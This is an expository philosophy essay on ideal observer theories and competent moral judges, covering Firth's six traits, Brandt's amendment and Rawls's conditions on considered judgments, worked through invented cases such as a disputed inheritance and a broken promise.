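# Ideal observers and competent moral judges as reliable conditions for moral judgment

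## Why philosophers describe a good moral judge

Moral philosophers describe ideal observers and competent moral judges to explain which moral judgments deserve trust. They specify the judge's traits and circumstances but leave open what the judge will conclude. An *ideal observer*, as Roderick Firth used the term in 1952, is a hypothetical judge with traits such as impartiality and full nonmoral knowledge, whose reactions settle whether a moral statement is true. A *competent moral judge* is a real person with enough intelligence, knowledge, reasonableness and sympathetic understanding to deserve trust on moral cases. The term comes from John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). An *idealizing condition* is any trait or circumstance that a theory requires before it gives a judge's response authority.

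The idea comes from ordinary life. Suppose a mother dies and leaves a house to her two children without saying how to divide it. The daughter gave up a salary and lived there for six years to nurse her mother. The son lived abroad, paid for the new roof, and has three children and no home of his own. Each thinks an even split would be unfair. More arguing is unlikely to help, but they may well agree on whom to ask. An old friend of the family might do, provided that she heard both of them out, gained nothing either way, and could imagine what it is like to nurse a parent for six years and to bring up three children in rented rooms. They would not ask the daughter's husband, who would live in the house if she got it, a neighbour who never heard about the roof, or an uncle who is still furious with the son over the funeral.

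So the siblings can agree on the friend while still disagreeing about the house. Rawls relies on this when he remarks that we recognize such people in everyday life, call them "reasonable" or "impartial", and want them to decide any case in which our own interests are at stake. Firth also looked at how people disqualify judges, including themselves. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell, 2018) quotes his observation that we sometimes disqualify ourselves from judging an ethical question because we cannot satisfactorily imagine some of the relevant facts.

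A sibling who only wanted the house would prefer a friendly judge to a fair one. Adam Smith describes a similar case in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). A man who bribes all the judges may win his lawsuit, but even their unanimous decision cannot assure him that he was in the right. If he had wanted only that assurance, he would never have bribed them.

### The rule against circularity

The strategy is to describe the judge first and derive the verdict from that description, so the description must not assume the verdict. Suppose the daughter defines a good judge as someone who appreciates that carers deserve more. A good judge would then favour her, but only because the definition repeats her claim to the larger share. Rawls writes that "a competent judge must not be defined in terms of what he says", nor by the principles he uses. He hopes to support certain principles by showing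 that competent judges seem to apply them intuitively when they decide cases. If applying those principles were what made the judges competent, their agreement would not support them. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, likewise says that if the judge's responses settle what is right, the conditions for being a good judge cannot consist in getting the right results.

The rule still allows some bad lists, such as "male landowners over forty", which refers to no verdict or principle. Rawls therefore adds that each trait must have a known connection with coming to know things. He considers it the mark of an ideology to award competence by race or class, where no such connection exists. Intelligence and knowledge easily meet this requirement, since they help in every type of inquiry. Sympathetic imagination is a harder case. Rawls writes that the intellectual traits "are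 found" to foster successful inquiry, but only that the habits of sympathy "are believed" to be necessary for fair decisions. It is not obvious what experience could support that belief, since nobody has an independent list of fair decisions to check it against.

The rule also governs what the judge may know. *Nonmoral facts* are facts that a person can state and know without already knowing what is right or wrong. The daughter's six years, the salary she gave up, the price of the roof and the mother's words at her last Christmas are all nonmoral facts. The mother's belief that carers deserve more, if she held it, is also a nonmoral fact, because the siblings can know that she held it without knowing whether she was right. If the daughter does deserve more, that is a moral fact. Some everyday descriptions mix the two kinds of fact. Saying "the son neglected his mother" both describes his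 absence and condemns it, whereas a careful statement of the nonmoral facts would give the number of visits and phone calls.

Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, gives a reason for restricting the judge to these qualities. A theory of this kind has to be more informative than the claim that an act is right if and only if a being who knows all the moral facts would approve of it. The daughter and the son could both accept that claim and be no closer to an answer. Requiring moral knowledge also creates a difficulty for anyone who only wants to find a reliable judge. To check that the family friend knew the moral facts, the siblings would have to know them already, and then they would not need the friend. The restriction may not keep out all moral assumptions, since critics charge, as Taliaferro reports, that impartiality is itself a moral ideal.

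### Two readings of one list

A good panel of wine tasters is sober, free of colds and experienced, and none of its members owns a vineyard. If someone asks them which year a wine comes from, these qualifications help them detect something that was true before they tasted it. If someone asks the same panel, with the same qualifications, whether the wine is delicious, we might say that there is nothing further to detect, and that a delicious wine is just one that pleases tasters in that condition.

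Lists of traits for moral judges can be read in the same two ways. On the *tracking reading*, good conditions help a judge detect moral facts that are independent of the judge. There is a fair way to divide the house, and the family friend is more likely than the furious uncle to find it. On the *constitutive reading*, the responses of a judge under good conditions make moral claims true. A division is fair only because such a judge would approve of it. Kawall (2006) draws this contrast in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*. On the theories he defends, actions are right precisely because an ideal observer would favour them, so ideal observers do not merely identify a rightness that the actions already had.

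Campbell writes the constitutive reading as a formula. Leaving out refinements, it runs:

*x* is morally valuable if and only if, and because, *x* elicits response *R* from agent *S*.

The doctrine's distinctive claim is that *x* is valuable because *S* responds with *R*. The tracking reading reverses the explanation, so that *S* responds with *R* because *x* is valuable. Someone who favours that reading could still accept that *x* is valuable if and only if *S* responds with *R*, at least for an agent who never errs. Real judges are fallible, so for them the tracking reading supports only the weaker claim that a judge's approval is good evidence of value.

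In practice, the two readings differ in how they treat error. On the tracking reading, it always makes sense to ask whether a well-placed judge got the case wrong. On the constitutive reading, a judge who really meets the conditions cannot be wrong, and only ordinary people who misjudge how she would react can make mistakes. Firth's theory is constitutive. Rawls mostly uses the language of tracking, since he picks traits that serve "coming to know" and looks for the judgments most likely to be correct. But he also holds that it makes no difference to his method whether those judgments arise from an intuition of special ethical properties or from emotional attitudes, so his language is not enough to show that he believes in independent moral facts.

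One can use the list without choosing between the readings. Taliaferro describes a moderate version of ideal observer theory, on which the traits spell out what people aim at when they inquire into a moral question. This version makes no claim about what "right" means. The son might condemn his sister's larger share and then add that he would approve of it if he were impartial, knew the facts and had a feeling for what her six years were like. People who disapprove of something often admit that they might be biased or ill informed. It is much stranger to keep disapproving while believing that the disapproval comes from one's own bias or ignorance, and this is strange whatever one thinks makes a division fair.

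### Hume, Smith and Mill

David Hume came to the idea of a good moral judge through a difficulty in his own theory, which he discusses in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He held that moral approval is a sentiment produced by sympathy with the people whom a character benefits or harms. But sympathy fades with distance, and esteem apparently does not. We feel more for our countrymen than for foreigners, yet approve equally of the same qualities "in China as in England". A diligent servant may stir more affection in us than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, but we do not conclude that the servant has the more laudable character, because we know how Brutus would affect us if we stood as near to him. Hume argues that we correct for our position, as we allow for distance when we see a beautiful face from twenty paces,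 and judge from "some steady and general points of view". Without this correction, he thinks, people could not converse about character on any reasonable terms. We also learn to overlook our own interest, and not to blame a man merely for opposing us where his interest conflicts with ours. Hume admits that our feelings often do not follow these corrections, and that sometimes we correct only our language.

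The later lists take from Hume the requirement that a judge set aside personal stakes and attachments. His wish for "a more stable judgment of things" also resembles a condition in Rawls, who counts a judgment only if competent judges elsewhere and at other times have decided similar cases the same way. But Hume mainly wanted to explain how people with different interests agree in their moral judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, it was later writers, including Smith, who used an impartial standpoint to assess and justify moral rules.

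Smith uses the same comparison with eyesight. From his desk, a huge landscape looks no bigger than the little window, and he can compare the hills with the room only by imagining himself about equally far from both. In the same way, a person's own interests look larger to him than other people's. Smith says that a man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would not sleep tonight, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. To weigh his interests against another's, he must look "with the eyes of a third person", who has no particular connection with either of them. Smith calls this figure the "impartial and well-informed spectator", and he lets people appeal to it against the praise and blame they actually receive, which may rest on ignorance. So the spectator, like Firth's observer, is hypothetical and can overrule public opinion. He also judges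 by imagining himself into the feelings of the people concerned. Firth's list includes a much stronger version of this ability, *omnipercipience*, the power to imagine vividly and at once all the relevant facts and experiences, and Rawls's includes a more modest one.

If people form their idea of an impartial spectator from dealings with their neighbours, that spectator might inherit the neighbours' prejudices. Slaveholders, for example, could be scrupulously impartial among themselves and still accept slavery. Ben-Moshe argues that more information and wider sympathy can extend the spectator's standpoint beyond the society it came from. He uses the example of John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In his 1788 essay, Newton reports facts, such as that he had often slept safely in African towns with only a mat for a door, and asks mothers to think of an infant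 whom a crewman threw overboard because its crying disturbed his sleep. Ben-Moshe grants that Newton's conversion to Christianity may explain part of the change, and that the essay does not prove that Newton reached a fully universal standpoint.

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), used judges for a narrower question, which of two pleasures is the more valuable. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, summarizes the test: one pleasure ranks above another if all or almost all of those "competently acquainted" with both decidedly prefer it. If the judges differ, the majority decides, in the passage that *A Defence of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism* takes up. Mill's judges are real people, there are many of them, and what qualifies them is having tried both things. Rawls's list includes a similar qualification, since his judge should as far as possible know the interests in a dispute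 from having experienced, in her own life, the goods they represent. (Mill also writes of a "disinterested and benevolent spectator" between one's own happiness and other people's, but as Campbell notes he does not elaborate.)

An obvious objection to Mill's test is that many people who have known intellectual pleasures drift into inferior ones. Mill answers that they have lost the capacity for the higher kind, and he doubts that anyone who remained equally susceptible to both ever knowingly and calmly preferred the lower. He may be right about these people, but his reply comes close to breaking the rule against circularity. He needs evidence of the lost capacity other than the preference for the lower pleasure, because otherwise his test disqualifies every judge who disagrees with him.

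Rawls and Firth turned these scattered figures into explicit lists of conditions, which raise three questions. First, what are the conditions? Rawls's "informed" judge is familiar with the case and knows what an average intelligent person knows, while Firth's knows every nonmoral fact. Second, are the conditions justified as ways of detecting moral truth, when nobody can check a moral judge's answers against a set of known correct ones? Third, how closely do *artificial moral advisors*, AI systems designed to help people decide what is morally right, resemble the judges Firth and Rawls described?

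## Firth's ideal observer

Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* appeared in March 1952, although some bibliographies date it to 1951, when the journal's volume began. It is a paper about meaning. Firth wanted to know what people assert when they call an act right or wrong, and he proposed that all such statements share one form:

"*x* is *P*" means that any ideal observer would react to *x* in a certain way under certain conditions.

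Here *P* stands for an ethical word such as "right" or "wrong". On this analysis, someone who calls a division of the mother's house unfair makes a claim about how a certain kind of being would respond to it, but doesn't have to think like that being to make the claim. Cynthia Stark, whom Kawall quotes in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, points out that Firth nowhere recommends imitating the observer when reasoning about a particular case. Similarly, a chemist can define water as H₂O without advising people to identify it by testing for hydrogen.

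Firth calls his analysis absolutist, dispositional and empirical. By "absolutist" he means "not relativist", rather than "allowing no exceptions". As Campbell explains, Firth counts an analysis as relativist if it essentially contains egocentric terms, words like "I" and "my" whose meaning varies with the speaker. If "fair" meant "I approve of it", the daughter could call a larger share for herself fair, the son could deny it, and both would be telling the truth about their own feelings. Firth's formula contains no egocentric term, so the siblings contradict each other and cannot both be right. Accounting for genuine disagreement is a standard difficulty for theories that tie moral statements to somebody's state of mind, and *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth by arguing that an analysis that is both absolutist and dispositional avoids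 it.

Firth's analysis is dispositional, meaning that it concerns what someone would do in certain circumstances. Sugar is soluble even if it is never put in water, and a moral statement can likewise be true even if no ideal observer has ever existed. C. D. Broad had examined an analysis of this type in 1944, on which a right act is one that would evoke a favourable moral emotion in any human being who contemplated it. Broad, according to Campbell, required little more of these human beings than freedom from ignorance and delusion, while Firth requires much more of his ideal observer. Firth calls his theory objectivist because it allows moral statements to be true in a world without conscious beings. Richard Brandt, his main early critic, later proposed to call a theory subjectivist if, on that theory, moral assertions imply that a certain sort of person would take a certain attitude. By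 that convention Firth is a subjectivist. The two men use the labels differently, but they do not disagree here about what the theory implies.

The analysis is empirical if it explains moral words entirely through claims that experience can in principle settle. Psychology can study knowledge, imagination, interests and reactions. "That was wrong" then becomes a hypothesis about how a certain type of mind would respond, and nobody needs a special faculty for perceiving wrongness. This works only if Firth can describe both the observer and the reaction without using moral words.

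The reaction is the harder of the two to describe. Firth uses the term *ethically significant reaction* for the kind of experience that people treat, in good conditions, as evidence for their moral judgments. A passer-by who sees a driver leave an injured cyclist in the road has such an experience before drawing any conclusion from it. One might describe it as an emotion, a desire that the driver turn back, or a sense that the situation demands something. Firth's formula allows any of these descriptions, as long as the reaction is not simply a moral belief. If the observer's "approval" of an act meant judging it to be right, the formula would explain rightness in terms of a judgment about rightness.

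### How Firth chose the traits

Firth begins with the procedures that people already treat as rational for settling moral questions, not with a picture of moral perfection. People collect facts, consult someone whose judgment they respect, pray or meditate, and try to calm feelings that they suspect of misleading them. Firth infers a trait of the ideal observer from each procedure. Someone who collects facts before judging presumably thinks that knowledge improves moral judgment, and someone who waits for his anger to pass presumably thinks that anger impairs it. Firth expects the traits inferred from different procedures to be compatible, since people look for much the same traits in a moral authority as they try to produce in themselves.

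Firth supports most of the ideal observer's traits by appealing to how people disqualify themselves as judges and how they rank one person above another, other things being equal. These practices show at most that having more of some quality is better than having less. Firth's observer has several of these qualities without limit, which requires a separate argument. He gives one for knowledge, but hardly any for imagination.

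Firth's evidence for each trait on the list is that people rely on it when they decide moral questions. This is good evidence about what they mean by "right" if, as Firth thinks, their procedures reveal their concept. Someone who suspected that the procedures themselves were mistaken would want a different kind of evidence. Brandt later used the observer for a purpose closer to that concern. As Ben-Moshe notes, Brandt's "Qualified Attitude Method" of 1959 mainly provides a standard for telling correct moral judgments from incorrect ones, whereas Firth was analysing the meaning of moral terms.

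### The six traits

The observer is **omniscient about nonmoral facts**. This condition excludes verdicts that further information would overturn, such as that of a neighbour who condemns a son for staying away from his mother, not knowing that she had asked him not to come. Firth does not limit the requirement to relevant facts because, he argues, that would make the definition circular. On his theory, calling a fact irrelevant to the rightness of an act means that an ideal observer would react to the act in the same way whether or not he knew the fact. Relevance is therefore defined in terms of the ideal observer and cannot be used to define him. Requiring all the facts avoids this problem, and including irrelevant facts does no harm because they do not change the observer's reaction. The observer may also know moral facts, which on this theory are facts about his own dispositions, but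 the definition does not require it.

Firth accepts that his ideal observer is far from any human judge. He writes, "Any plausible description of an ideal observer will be a partial description of God." Ben-Moshe quotes this line as evidence that Firth idealizes too much.

The observer is **omnipercipient**, meaning that he can visualize all actual facts and the consequences of every possible act at once, "just as vividly as he would if he were actually perceiving them all". This condition is meant to rule out knowing a fact but giving it no weight, as someone might do with a casualty figure. Firth suggests that people fail to treat strangers like brothers largely because they cannot imagine a stranger's joys and sorrows as vividly as a brother's.

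Campbell finds no more detailed argument than this, and he raises two difficulties. First, picturing something differs from imagining what it is like for someone to undergo it, and only the second ability is obviously relevant to morality. Second, imagination alone doesn't make anyone kind. A vindictive person who could perfectly imagine other people's pain would only become better at causing it. Campbell also reports Connie Rosati's argument that every person has a particular psychological perspective, and that no single perspective allows an accurate assessment of everyone else's experiences. If she is right, omnipercipience may be impossible for any being, not just for humans.

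Campbell's own solution is to drop the requirement of vivid imagination. A friend of his hates beetroot chips and cannot imagine enjoying them, but buys them for Campbell because he knows Campbell likes them. The example shows that knowledge can replace vivid imagination in someone who already cares. Firth does not stipulate that his observer cares about anyone, so Firth needs the requirement more than Campbell does.

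The observer is **disinterested**, meaning that he has no interest in particular persons or things as such. In Firth's sense, an interest is particular if it depends on a property that one cannot state without a proper name or a word like "I", "my" or "here". A judge who wants the new hospital in his own town because it is his has a particular interest, while one who wants it in the town with the most sick people has a general interest. Being disinterested excludes favouritism towards oneself, one's friends and one's country, but the observer may still have general interests, such as wanting people to be healthy.

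Firth needs this definition because "impartial" is ambiguous. People sometimes call a judge impartial when they mean that he gave each side what it deserved, a sense that the rule against circularity forbids. But the definition does not exclude every prejudice. A judge who disliked all red-haired people, including himself if he were one, would have no particular interest in Firth's sense, because "red-haired" is a general property that anyone can state without names or pronouns. To exclude him, one must rely on the observer's knowledge and imagination, or on the requirement that he be otherwise normal.

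Firth's observer is **dispassionate**, meaning that it is incapable of emotions such as jealousy, self-love and personal hatred, which are directed at particular individuals as such. Many summaries give only the word, without this narrower definition, and so suggest a judge without feelings. Firth lists the trait separately because a judge with nothing to gain can still be unfair. The furious uncle has no claim on the house, but his anger at the son would distort his view of any division.

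The narrow definition also fits the rest of the theory better. If the ethically significant reaction is an emotion, an observer without emotions could never have it, and every statement that some act is right or wrong would be false. It would also be odd to call someone "otherwise normal" who had never felt pity or indignation. The narrow definition also weakens a common line of criticism. Campbell reports that Jonathan Harrison, commenting on Firth in 1956, found Adam Smith's spectator more plausible because sympathy stirs that spectator's passions. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the judge should be passionate, partly because passion supplies a motive to act. Both objections would be strong against a judge who felt nothing, but they are weaker against Firth's observer, who can still feel for anyone in the son's position despite being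 unable to hate the son.

Firth's ideal observer does not have to be loving or compassionate, however. Firth says that adding these virtues to the observer's required characteristics would not be a logical mistake, but he leaves them out because they make someone a better person without necessarily making him a better judge. Their value to a judge "considered solely as a judge" seems to him to lie in the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them. A compassionate person pays attention to other people and so learns more about their lives, and is less absorbed in his own advantage. Since the observer already has complete knowledge and no particular interests, Firth thinks compassion would add nothing. Readers have not always noticed this. In a 1972 summary that cites only Firth, R. M. Hare describes the observer as "equally benevolent" to everyone concerned, a condition that other philosophers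 have proposed.

Firth's argument works only if a judge needs nothing from compassion beyond knowledge and impartiality. But a compassionate person also minds when others suffer, and someone could lack that concern while knowing exactly how much pain an act will cause and having no favourites among the victims.

Firth's observer is **consistent**, which means that the observer's ethically significant reactions to any one act are always exactly alike. A judge who condemns an act one day but not the next, having learned nothing new, lacks this trait. Firth does not also require the observer to treat similar cases alike, though most people expect this of a consistent judge, because verdicts about different acts never logically contradict each other. If a judge approves of one broken promise and condemns another, some principle will always permit both verdicts, perhaps by citing a small difference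 between the cases. Calling the verdicts inconsistent assumes that the difference does not matter morally, and a definition of the observer must not assume that.

**Otherwise normal.** In every other respect the observer is like an ordinary human being. The first five traits leave most of the observer's mind undescribed. A being could know everything, favour no one and be consistent, yet still respond to human affairs in a way no person would recognize. This sixth condition keeps the observer's reactions human, and Firth also uses it to indicate that a judge needs no further excellences. When the list is applied to a case, much of the result depends on this condition.

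### A broken promise

Suppose Nadia has promised to collect her brother from hospital at five o'clock after a minor operation. On the way she meets an elderly stranger whose dog has run off near a main road. She stops and helps him look for an hour until they find the dog, while her brother waits in the lobby, sore and worried. Was it wrong to break the promise?

An omniscient observer knows what Nadia said to her brother and how he understood it. He knows that her phone was dead, that her brother could have afforded a taxi, and that the dog would have reached the road within minutes if nobody had looked for it. Most real-life arguments about such a case are about facts like these, so omniscience would settle much of the disagreement. Because the observer is also omnipercipient, he imagines the hour in the lobby and the old man's panic as vividly as if he were living through them. This keeps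 him from discounting the brother's discomfort as undramatic, as someone who had met only the man and his dog might.

Because the observer is disinterested, he does not side with the brother for being that particular person. He may still give weight to the man in the lobby being Nadia's brother, since being the brother of the person who made the promise is a general property that people in many other cases share. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* draws on Stark's defence of impartial theories, which includes the point that an impartial observer can approve of people who favour those they love. Because the observer is dispassionate, he bears no grudge against Nadia for the other times she was late, though he knows about all of them. And because he is consistent, he will react next week as he does today.

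The first five traits do not give the observer a verdict. He knows that Nadia broke her word and that she saved a dog and spared a stranger grief, but he still has to weigh the promise against the good she did. One person with all this information might feel that the brother had a claim on Nadia's hour that the old man did not have. Another might feel that the dog's life matters more than an hour's discomfort, even given the promise. Neither need be ignorant, unimaginative, biased, angry or inconsistent. The verdict comes from the observer's ordinary human responses, and the formula requires that *any* ideal observer would share it. If normal people's responses differ even in these conditions, it would be true neither that Nadia acted wrongly nor that she acted rightly.

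Richard Henson raised a more radical version of this problem in 1956. He saw no reason to suppose that Firth's observer would approve even of people being happy rather than unhappy, other things being equal. One can reply that ordinary people generally prefer others to be happy, and that the observer is otherwise ordinary. Campbell answers that some people enjoy others' misery and some are indifferent to it, so a sadist or a psychopath could meet the first five conditions. If "normal" is meant to exclude them, it needs a definite meaning. It might mean statistically typical, but then if an accident killed everyone except the sadists, sadism would become normal and cruelty would presumably become right.

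A more careful definition ties "normal" to what is typical of human beings as they actually are now, so the accident leaves the standard unchanged. David Lewis, who accepted a theory of this type, admitted that some unease remains. We might have been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze", and we could then have fixed the meaning of "value" by those responses, exactly as we now do by our actual ones. Neither Lewis nor Campbell treats this as a refutation, but it shows how much Firth's theory depends on human psychology as it happens to be. The five demanding traits improve the observer's information and remove certain distortions, but what the observer then cares about still depends on human psychology.

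### Brandt's amendment

Richard Brandt, a sympathetic critic, discussed the theory in print in 1955, and Firth replied the same year. Brandt lists seven merits, which Kawall quotes in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*. The theory counts as relevant all the facts that people on reflection take to be morally relevant. It explains why right acts can have so little else in common, since returning a wallet and jumping into a river need only draw the same reaction for both to be right. It explains how two people can agree completely about what an act was like and still disagree about whether it was wrong. It gives feelings, especially sympathy, a proper place in moral thinking, which fits the old idea that moral experience combines knowledge with emotion. It still allows moral opinions to be criticized objectively as correct or incorrect.

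The sixth merit, and the closest to ordinary practice, is that the theory explains why people facing a moral decision value the advice of someone knowledgeable, impartial and consistent, and why they abandon earlier opinions that they now trace to self-interest or ignorance. The last merit comes from a comparison with the emotive theory, which holds that moral statements express feelings and do not report facts. Brandt thinks that Firth can say better what makes a fact ethically relevant, and can explain why people's moral judgments do not always match their attitudes. On Firth's theory, a man can judge that a rival acted well and still be unable to feel any warmth about it, because his judgment is about an ideal observer's reaction.

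Brandt's main proposed change is to replace omniscience and omnipercipience with one much smaller requirement. The observer needs to be vividly aware only of the facts that would affect his reaction if he were disinterested, dispassionate and otherwise normal. Brandt adds that this is all an ideal observer needs, and he does not mention consistency in the passage. He also preferred a relativist form of the theory, as Campbell notes, so he did not share Firth's view that moral statements have the same meaning whoever makes them.

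Brandt can avoid the apparent circularity that led Firth to require omniscience by defining the ideal observer in two stages, so that the definition never refers to itself. He starts with a person who is disinterested, dispassionate and normal, without specifying what that person knows. He then collects the facts that would change this person's reactions to a given case. The ideal observer for that case is a second person who has the same character and knows all of those facts.

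Firth therefore objects on different grounds. Whether a fact changes a person's reaction depends on what else he knows, and any fact can seem irrelevant to someone whose other beliefs are incomplete enough. Suppose someone knows that a man and a woman are not married, but does not know that they are engaged. He then learns that the man has married someone else. The news does not change his reaction, because he does not know that the man has broken a promise. By Brandt's test the marriage is irrelevant, even though it broke the engagement.

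Campbell tries to rescue Brandt by testing each fact against every possible background. Write *R*(*K*) for the reaction of someone who has the right character and knows only the facts in the set *K*. In effect, Campbell's proposal is that

a fact *f* is relevant if and only if, for some set of facts *K*, *R*(*K* together with *f*) differs from *R*(*K*).

Campbell's example is a husband who gives his wife lilies. They make her smile because they show that he cares, and they make her laugh because lilies featured in a funny episode in their past. An observer who already knows about the laughter is in favour of the gift, and learning about the smile changes nothing. But an observer who knows neither fact would change his reaction on learning about the smile, so the smile is relevant. By the same test, the man's marriage is relevant in the case of the engaged couple, since it makes a great difference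 to someone who knows about the engagement. Nobody could carry out the test in practice, because even ten facts can be learned in more than three and a half million orders, but Campbell only needs the set of relevant facts to be well defined.

This test seems to count every fact as relevant. Suppose a man promised to marry a woman and then married someone else. Since he did make the promise, and Mars does have two moons, it is true in the logician's sense of "if" that if Mars has two moons, then he promised to marry her. An observer who knows this conditional and knows about the marriage, but not about the promise, can infer that the man broke his word once he learns how many moons Mars has. His reaction changes, so the test counts the number of moons as relevant to the ethics of the engagement. One can construct a similar conditional for any fact, and Campbell's own observer draws every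 valid inference from what he knows. Campbell could try to exclude such artificial conditionals from the facts he tests, but he would need a rule for doing so that did not already rely on a notion of relevance. He does allow that a properly informed observer might know every nonmoral fact, but then the amendment leads back to the omniscience that Brandt had hoped to avoid.

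## Rawls's competent judges and considered judgments

Rawls asked how people could settle their moral disputes, and set aside the question Firth took up a year later, which was what people mean when they call an act right. This change of question dates from Rawls's 1950 doctoral dissertation, part of which became the *Outline*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes the change as a turn from analysing moral concepts, then an influential programme, to characterizing a general method of moral decision.

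Rawls opens *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* by asking whether any reasonable procedure can decide, at least in some cases, which of several competing interests should prevail. He thinks the objectivity of ethics depends only on whether such a procedure exists. Science is objective because people have reliable methods for testing its claims. Ethics would be objective in the same sense if people had a reliable method for testing moral rules, even if moral codes varied from country to country.

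Rawls first selects a class of people, then a class of their judgments, and finally looks for principles that would reproduce those judgments.

### Four marks of a competent judge

A competent judge needs some intelligence, by which Rawls means roughly what intelligence tests measure. The judge "need not be more than normally intelligent", because Rawls assumes that ordinary people have moral insight too, not only brilliant ones. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, note that for the early Rawls any adult of intellectual integrity with some basic education qualifies, whatever their social or cultural background.

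The required knowledge is also modest. The judge knows what an average intelligent person knows about the world, including the usual consequences of common actions, and knows the particular facts of the case. Someone deciding how to divide the mother's house must know about the nursing and the roof but does not need a degree in property law.

The judge must also be reasonable, for which Rawls gives four tests. A reasonable person is willing to use the standards of inductive logic, the ordinary rules for weighing evidence, in deciding what to believe. Faced with a moral question, she looks for reasons for and against each option. She keeps an open mind, so that further evidence or argument can change her existing opinions. Finally, she knows, or tries to know, her own emotional, intellectual and moral leanings, and tries to allow for them. She realizes that some prejudice may remain, but does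 not conclude that it will inevitably decide her judgment.

The last mark is sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, for which there are three tests. First, the judge should know as many of these interests as possible from her own experience. Second, where she lacks the experience, she must be able to imagine what an interest means to the people who have it, without judging its worth by her own preferences. A family friend who has always liked renting must not conclude that the son's wish for a home of his own counts for little. Third, the judge must consider all the competing interests and appraise each as carefully as if it were her own. She then decides as her sense of justice requires. Rawls does not say how that sense weighs one interest against another, so his list leaves the same gap that Firth filled with "otherwise normal".

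Rawls admits that the tests are vague and that some people would be borderline cases. He proposes to rely on those who pass them beyond reasonable doubt.

### Seven conditions on the judgment

Competent people can still judge badly when they are frightened, rushed or poorly informed. A *considered judgment* is therefore one that a competent judge makes in circumstances that exclude common sources of error. Suppose the siblings ask the family friend about the house. Rawls would first require that the verdict cannot hurt her, so her judgment does not count if she rents her flat from the daughter and might lose it. She also must not stand to gain from the decision in any immediate and personal way. The case must be an actual conflict of interests, preferably one that is not especially difficult and is likely to arise in ordinary life. She must have looked carefully into the facts, and both siblings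 must have had a fair chance to state their side.

Three further conditions concern the judgment itself. The friend must feel certain of it. It must be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way. It must also be intuitive, meaning that she did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles. She may think about the house for a month and use a common-sense rule such as "keep your promises", but she may not derive the answer from a moral theory.

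Strictly speaking, no verdict on this house can be a considered judgment, because the family is invented. The requirement that cases be real also excludes judgments about runaway trolleys and most other imaginary cases moral philosophers now discuss.

Rawls's judge needs less than Firth's observer in almost every respect. She needs good knowledge of one case and a careful imagination of the interests in it, while Firth's observer must be omniscient and omnipercipient. She must have nothing to gain in this case, but she need not be disinterested by nature. She may even feel personal hatred, as long as she knows this and tries to correct for it. Rawls asks for more only on consistency, since he requires many judges to agree on similar cases, while Firth requires one observer to react in the same way to the same act. Rawls counts cases as similar if "the relevant facts and the competing interests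 are similar", so he relies on a notion of relevance that Firth deliberately kept out of his own definition.

### The reasons Rawls gives

Rawls states a reason for every condition. The table sets them out. The classification in the last column is not his.

| Condition | Rawls's reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Normal intelligence | Every type of inquiry needs intelligence; ordinary people have moral insight as well as brilliant ones | Conducive to knowledge |
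| Ordinary knowledge and the facts of the case | The more people know, the likelier they are to succeed in further inquiry | Conducive to knowledge |
| Reasonableness | A good investigator needs the intellectual virtues | Conducive to knowledge; knowing one's own leanings also removes bias |
| Sympathetic knowledge | People believe that fair decisions require it | Conducive to knowledge, if the belief is true |
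| Verdict cannot hurt the judge | Fear obstructs the determination of justice | Removing bias |
| Judge does not stand to gain | Partiality obstructs the determination of justice | Removing bias |
| Actual conflict, preferably ordinary and not too hard | People know such problems and have had a chance to reflect on them | Partly conducive to knowledge, partly convenience |
| Careful inquiry and a fair hearing | Without the relevant facts, a just decision comes only by chance | Conducive to knowledge |
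| Judge feels certain | It is more profitable to study judgments that feel correct than ones that seem wrong or confused even to their makers | Convenience |
| Stability | It seems unreasonable to be confident in a judgment if competent people disagree about it | Conducive to knowledge, with agreement as the evidence |
| Intuitive judgment | Judgments that people reach by applying a principle cannot honestly test that principle | Preventing circularity |

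Most of these conditions are claims about reliability, but the requirement that judgments be intuitive is not. Rawls includes it only because he wants to use the judgments to test principles, and a judgment derived from a principle cannot test that principle. The requirement could even make the judgments less reliable. If sound moral principles exist, someone who applied them carefully would presumably judge better than someone who relied on intuition. Rawls recognizes this difference, writing that the requirements for considered judgments select those most likely to come from a competent judge's habits of mind, except for the requirements he needs to prevent circularity.

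The requirement that a judgment feel certain is also weak as a claim about reliability. Rawls distinguishes this feeling, which he calls "certitude", from certainty, a logical relation between a claim and its evidence. He says only that confident judgments are more profitable to study. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues for dropping the confidence requirement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a case that supports him. Someone with far-right commitments feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty, but has little confidence in it. Admitting only confident judgments would exclude the ones that might have corrected this person's other views.

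Rawls's ban on hypothetical cases needs a better argument than the one he gives. Familiarity is a good reason to prefer ordinary cases to strange ones, but an invented quarrel over a house is more familiar than many real disputes, such as those about patent law. He could have argued instead that people take more care when something depends on their answer.

Unlike the other conditions, stability depends on what other judges have decided, so a judge cannot satisfy it by preparing better. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, points out that this makes near-unanimity part of the definition of considered judgments, so competent judges cannot have conflicting ones.

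### "Coming to know" and its proviso

Rawls comes closest to arguing that competent judges are reliable when he claims that each trait of a competent judge serves "the purpose of coming to know". The evidence for this claim is the general experience that ignorant and closed-minded people tend to do badly at inquiry, and that experience comes mostly from fields where someone can check the answers.

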